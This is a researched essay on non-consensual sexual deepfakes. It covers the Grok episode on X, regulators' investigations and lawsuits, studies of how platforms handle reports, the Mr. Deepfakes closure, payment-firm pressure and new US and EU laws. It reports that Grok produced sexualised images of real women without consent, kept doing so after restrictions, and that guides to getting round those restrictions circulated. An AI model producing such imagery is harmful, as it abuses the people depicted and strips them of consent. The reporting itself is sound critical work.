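The images spread beyond X. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026) covers the case of Kylie Brewer, who learned from strangers' messages in the first week of January that someone had opened an OnlyFans account in her name with nudes of her made with Grok. Even if X had deleted its copies that day, she would still have had to deal with OnlyFans.

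That week, in 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026), Cole called events on X "an escalation of the way it's always been". The article places Grok in a years-long history of abuse on the platform, and the cosplayers' account is one example of that abuse. She thought the behaviour behind sharing such images had hardly changed since 2017, whether people made them with AI or stole them from a private account.

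That description fits the users, but the company's role had changed. In 2018, Twitter had promised to suspend the original poster of any non-consensual intimate image, but now the original poster was often X's own chatbot, Grok. X first blamed the users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

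X could also prevent the images from being made, which a platform that only hosts images cannot do. On 8 January, it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Neither step required anyone to find and report images, and X could have taken both before the feature became popular.

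Even with the restrictions, Grok's account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and users could make sexual images privately in the Grok app and on its website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Guides to getting round the restrictions were publicly available. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented.

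### The investigations into X

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after welcoming X's new restrictions three days later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The law firm Katten explains that British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post, but does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom is therefore investigating X, which runs the network, but not xAI, which built the tool.

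On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. Ofcom says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it will give another update before the end of the year. Before it can fine X, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond.

The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December either. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of its service as the Digital Services Act requires. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X has published three annual risk reports under the act, and that none mentions Grok. One of the reports classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members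 for most of 2025.

French police raided X's Paris offices in February. In May, the city's public prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges after Musk failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor wants the judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. The states allege that the companies deliberately kept Grok's safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article. No court has yet ruled on those claims. Three anonymous plaintiffs had already brought a class action against xAI in March, arguing that its own systems created the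 images of them. If a court agrees, Section 230 may do little to protect xAI, since the law covers material that someone else supplied.

### Testing the pattern

Cole's cases suggest that Twitter responded to journalists while ignoring reports from users. But a journalist is much more likely to hear about a report that failed than one that worked, so her cases cannot show how often users' reports failed.

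In a controlled test for *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity in more than three weeks.

The difference is too large to be chance. X could take an image down within a day but did so for only one group, most likely for legal reasons. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable for the infringement, whereas in 2024 no federal law required it to act on a report of non-consensual nudity. Copyright notices are little use to most targets of deepfakes because they don't own the footage. The test was small and covered one platform before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so we can't infer from it how X handles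 such reports today.

*Mapping the Burden*, a June 2026 Harvard study by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, compared the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. Between February and May, the researchers went through each system step by step as a target would, recording the screens, categories and replies. This method shows how hard it is to complain, but not whether complaints succeed.

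X's menu had improved since Cole described it. It now had a category called "Private or Non-Consensual Content" and a separate form for reports under the new act. Reddit, where users in 2018 had to click through five screens, listed non-consensual intimate media as a main category. X's definition, however, still referred to pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, close to the wording Reddit had replaced in 2018 because it did not clearly cover fakes. (Elsewhere X's policy does mention media "created or shared without consent".)

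While reviewing a report, TikTok and X hid the image from the person who had reported it but left it visible to everyone else. The other companies did not say what they did during a review. No company gave a clear timetable or a way to ask about progress. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of those who had reported intimate images received no response. About 41 per cent had reported content more than three times to try to get one.

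They recommend that platforms remove a reported image first and verify the complaint later. People could use false reports to take down lawful material. Meta's figures give some idea of how often removals can be wrong. In the last quarter of 2025, users appealed against 894,000 decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored the content in 750,000 of those cases. Most of that material was probably unrelated to NCII, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Still, a remove-first rule would need a quick appeal process.

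Only X and Reddit published separate figures for NCII. X received 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024, but its latest report did not cover the Grok episode. Reddit received 137,536 in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 per cent, or about 68,000. Journalists can have prompted only a tiny share of those, so ordinary complaints often work, at least on Reddit. We don't know how many of the rejected reports were valid, so we can't say how often valid complaints fail.

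StopNCII, a free service, is a partial alternative. It lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, which participating platforms can use to block matching uploads without waiting for a report on each copy. But the person must already have the image, and, as at Pornhub, fingerprinting can miss edited copies and cannot catch new images such as those Grok generates. Ofcom recommended this kind of detection in May, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures against intimate images and deepfakes in place.

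## Cole's verdict on self-regulation, and the evidence for and against it

Cole has given her view of what platforms can do about deepfakes in essays, news reports and interviews over eight years. She has argued that platforms cannot rely on software to find the videos, that men make them out of a sense of entitlement to women's bodies, and that the business has kept growing despite the rules against it. These claims are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

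### What she has argued

In an essay for Motherboard about nine months after her first article, Cole wrote that deepfake makers would keep finding ways around detection. Her main example was University at Albany research that used blinking to detect deepfakes. People seldom post photographs of themselves with their eyes shut, so a network trained on posted photographs produced faces that hardly blinked. But one of the researchers, Siwei Lyu, conceded that a maker could beat the test by adding pictures of the target blinking. Lyu had a better method but would not describe it because he wanted to keep a small lead. Cole wanted the technical work to continue, but thought it could not settle how platforms should moderate abusive users.

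Later evidence mostly supports her. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher who appeared with Cole in Science Friday's radio interview *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (22 January 2026), said that people in his laboratory's studies did no better than chance at telling real photographs from fake ones. In August, Cole's colleague Maiberg (2026) reported in *Subtlefakes* that slightly altered images of women were spreading on X and were much harder to spot. Many show no nudity, only more revealing clothes or a changed body, so a filter for nude images would miss them.

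A platform does not always need to know whether a video is fake, because rules against non-consensual intimate imagery are based on consent and cover both real and fabricated recordings. Pornhub later required proof of consent from everyone in a video, which does not depend on detecting fakes. A company with an image generator can also block it from making such imagery. Farid noted that many of the prompts Grok accepted would not work on ChatGPT or Gemini. Cole's argument is therefore strong against detection software on hosting sites but much weaker against self-regulation in general.

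Her June 2018 essay for Vice examines why men make deepfakes. She had spent weeks watching deepfakes in forums where makers discussed real women in terms of datasets and training times. A minor YouTube celebrity, close to tears, told her that viewers of middle-school age had found the videos and wanted to know if it was really her. Cole traced deepfakes to men who "see no harm in treating women as mere images", and complained that news coverage had overlooked them and focused on faked videos of politicians. If she is right, deleting these men's videos will not stop them from wanting to make more.

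The choice of targets fits this explanation. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined more than 2,000 AI models built to depict particular people and found that 96 per cent were of women. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), a study of a site where users offer rewards for AI images, women outnumbered men among deepfake targets by about nine to one. These figures don't explain why the makers choose women, though. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites earlier research that lists financial gain among the main motives, along with curiosity, power and revenge. The motive matters because people who sell deepfakes may stop once they can no longer make money from them, whatever they think of women.

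By January 2026 Cole was tired of the subject. She wrote in her 404 Media article on Grok that almost nothing had changed in how society views such images. Somebody occasionally went to jail, she wrote, but "otherwise the industry is bigger than ever". That September, Cole (2026) added in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that deepfakes had only become easier to make and more widespread in nine years, and that people had always been able to find them through ordinary searches and social networks.

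The growth is hard to dispute. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 models of real people, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 websites that sell fabricated nudes, a business that barely existed when the five platforms announced their bans. But growth alone does not show that the bans failed. Over the same years, deepfakes became much easier to make, requiring only a phone and one picture instead of a gaming computer and hundreds of pictures. Without the bans, the number of deepfakes might have risen even faster.

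### The remedies she named

On Science Friday, Cole said that Apple is strict about pornographic apps yet still offered the Grok app, in which people were making worse images than those in the X feed. She assumed that Apple tolerated it because of Elon Musk's wealth and power. She wanted consequences for large platforms, and suggested that app stores could at least suspend an app until its owner cleaned it up. She expected "a free-for-all" if nothing happened to X.

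Cole also called for technical guardrails, regulation and "good laws". Her longest-term proposal was to teach children about consent and bodily autonomy from an early age, which she thought might show results in 10 to 15 years. She also wanted to reduce the stigma against porn performers and other sex workers, because a sexual deepfake is an effective weapon only while people look down on women who appear in pornography.

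App-store rules are a form of self-regulation, and Cole objects to their uneven enforcement, in which stores remove a small developer's app but not Musk's. Farid, who spoke just before her, also wanted lawsuits against the companies and pressure on the advertisers and payment firms that do business with them. Cole said her thinking echoed his.

### Mr. Deepfakes

When Reddit closed r/deepfakes, Cole predicted that the makers would carry on elsewhere. The best-known case is Mr. Deepfakes, a video host and forum that opened in February 2018, soon after the ban. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, two researchers at Princeton, quote figures published by Han and colleagues in 2025, which show that 1,880 users had contributed media and the site held 48,734 posts. The material also remained easy to find. Han and colleagues were willing to name Mr. Deepfakes partly because it was already the top search result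 for celebrity sexual deepfakes.

Mr. Deepfakes closed on 5 May 2025. A notice told visitors that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported at the time that nobody outside the site knew which provider had left or why.

There are at least two plausible explanations. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, on 28 April, and the provider may have wanted to avoid involvement in what was about to become a federal crime. Journalists from several countries had also been investigating the site, and Der Spiegel said in January 2025 that it had identified the man behind it. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, wrote that Mr. Deepfakes shut down "following" an investigation by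 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat, which gives the order of events but not the cause. The notice may also be unreliable, since the operator wrote it.

If the notice is accurate, a supplier did in one step what seven years of bans on other platforms had not done. Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan have since studied how many such suppliers there are, and Cole reported on their study in September 2026. Over six weeks in February and March, they collected 400 web addresses, narrowed them to 88 sites actively hosting NCII, and used public tools to identify each site's suppliers. Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton dominated. Most of these companies' terms forbid illegal use, but here too the sites stayed up despite the rules.

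Google told Cole that it could not investigate without a list of the sites. WordPress replied that it is open-source software that anyone may use, and that it hosts nothing. Farid answered that WordPress.com, a separate service, does host websites. WordPress has a point about the software, because nobody can take it back from a site that already runs it. Cloudflare, which provided the largest share of services, could withdraw them, but it did not answer Cole's questions.

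### Whether bans only move the practice

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the closure of Mr. Deepfakes to test what happens when a major site disappears. They collected weekly counts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the message board 4chan and two large pornography sites that they chose not to name. To estimate what would have happened without the closure, they combined each site's figures for other kinds of pornography into a mixture, called a synthetic control, that matched deepfake activity before the closure. They then compared this control with the deepfake activity that followed.

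Deepfake activity showed no lasting fall on any of the three sites. New posts and requests rose above the estimate, and in some cases the number of new contributors did too. The researchers concluded that the closure and the approaching law had mainly redistributed the activity. They also found no sign that any of the sites was removing deepfakes.

This is good evidence that closing one site does not end the practice, but it does not show that closing one has no effect. The study followed only three destinations, so total activity across the web could have fallen even as these three grew. On one of the unnamed sites, the increase began before either event. AI tools were also improving throughout 2025, which would have raised deepfake activity but not, for example, the sharing of ordinary celebrity photographs. A synthetic control built from other genres therefore cannot separate that growth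 from an influx of Mr. Deepfakes users. The law was only a signal at that stage, because platforms had no duty to remove content until the following May.

Studies of other forums give more support to bans. A 2017 study by Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined Reddit's 2015 closure of two hate forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. More members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. In 2021 Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that had moved from Reddit to their own websites. Both had fewer active users and newcomers after the move, although members of r/The_Donald became more hostile. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the wider literature mixed, because other researchers have found that banned groups stay active in less visible places.

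Those studies measured speech and posting, and their results may not apply to deepfakes. A forum that loses half its members does half as much talking, but a single maker can keep producing deepfakes for thousands of viewers. No study seems to have measured how closing r/deepfakes affected the number of deepfakes. The nearest is a 2023 study by Timmerman and colleagues, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe as an account of the rise of Mr. Deepfakes after the ban. It can show where the community gathered next, but not how large it would have grown if Reddit had not banned it.

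There is still a reasonable case that the ban helped. The subreddit had been growing quickly on one of the most visited sites in the world, where people who had never looked for deepfakes could come across them. After the ban, a newcomer had to know what to search for. One of the unnamed sites in the Princeton study also hides its deepfake section from anyone without an account. Registration is free, so it will not stop a determined user, but it does reduce the number of people who see a video by accident.

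That reduction matters to the women in the videos. Cole said on Science Friday that targets often most want the images to stop spreading, because they lose job opportunities, withdraw from public conversation, and do not know which colleagues or classmates have seen them. A ban on a large platform can spare a woman some of this even if the maker never stops. Although the 2018 bans look like a failure if judged by the number of deepfakes in existence, they probably did some good by reducing how many of a target's acquaintances were likely to come across one, but nobody has measured this effect.

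### Payment firms and Civitai

Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, shows how a voluntary rule can change when money is at stake. It hosted most of the 35,000 models in *Deepfakes on Demand*, although its terms already appeared to forbid such content. In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company attributed the ban partly to new regulation in the United States and Europe. The article also described mounting pressure from payment processors and from 404 Media's own reporting. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the makers of such content significantly, "at least temporarily".

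The new ban on all models of real people was also easier to enforce than the old rule. Moderators no longer had to guess whether somebody intended to use a model of an actress for pornography; they only had to recognise her or read the label. The ban did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Payment pressure can affect more than the abusive material it targets, as Pornhub's performers had found in 2020. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models in general as well as those of real celebrities. Companies can also find other ways to be paid. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew, and they conclude from earlier research that cutting off money has had only limited deterrent effects. *Mapping the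 Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, likewise found that sellers of nudify tools used complex payment arrangements to evade enforcement.

Pressure on payments seems to work best on a company that wants to stay respectable. Civitai had investors and Pornhub had a large legitimate business, and both changed their rules. An anonymous operator who takes cryptocurrency has less to lose.

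### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to do part of what they had promised voluntarily. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. The FTC enforces this duty, and prosecutors enforce the act's criminal provisions.

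Under the duty, platforms still moderate reactively, but they now have a deadline. There is some reason to think a legal deadline will help, because X had removed images reported for copyright infringement within about a day while ignoring reports of non-consensual nudity. All the major platforms had set up a way to request removal by the time the duty began, according to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026). Advocates told Axios that they still could not see how companies decided what to take down, and that they expected to learn this only through lawsuits.

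Enforcement against platforms has so far consisted mainly of warnings. The FTC wrote to at least 15 companies before the deadline, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide from a privacy professionals' association. The agency also opened a website where people can report a platform that has missed the 48-hour limit for removals, and in September it published instructions, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the act yet.

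Individuals have fared worse. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, covered the case of James Strahler, an Ohio man whom a court sentenced to 15 years in September. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the sentence was not only for deepfakes of adults. Six days later she reported from a press conference at which the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 deepfake websites that depicted about 1,200 people. His office believed it was the largest such seizure ever. Bragg relied on a 2023 New York law. Federal agencies had seized two similar domains in June. Prosecutors can thus act against sites whose owners have no interest in regulating themselves, though only one group of sites at a time.

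Farid said on Science Friday that the removal duty "puts the burden on the victim to police the internet". A target has to find each image before she can report it, and platforms have to look only for identical copies. Harlan and colleagues similarly say that platforms' reporting systems leave the burden of harm on survivors.

The other objection is that platforms will remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". A company risks a federal case if it leaves up a validly reported image, but little more than annoying a user if it deletes a lawful one, so with two days to decide it has a strong incentive to delete. This objection is compatible with Farid's, because the process could be exhausting for a woman with hundreds of images to report and still be easy for somebody who wants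 to silence a critic with one false claim.

Cole has reported free-speech advocates' concerns about censorship without adopting them. Her own criticism concerns the people deepfake laws leave out. In 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind*, written while Congress was considering federal bills, she pointed out that "there are at least two people in every deepfake": the woman whose face the maker has added and another person, usually a porn performer, whose face he has covered and whose body he has used without asking. A right to have images of yourself removed may not help a performer whom nobody can recognise.

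### The European ban on nudify apps

The European Union has gone further and banned AI nudify apps. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and is part of a package of amendments to EU digital law known as the AI Omnibus. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* attributes it to an intense public backlash. The ban is meant to stop people from making the pictures, so it does not depend on a woman first discovering one of herself, as the American removal duty does.

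It is too early to know whether the ban works. Copies of DeepNude kept circulating after its maker withdrew it, which suggests one difficulty. The ban should have more effect on services that run on a company's own servers, because the company can switch them off for everyone at once.
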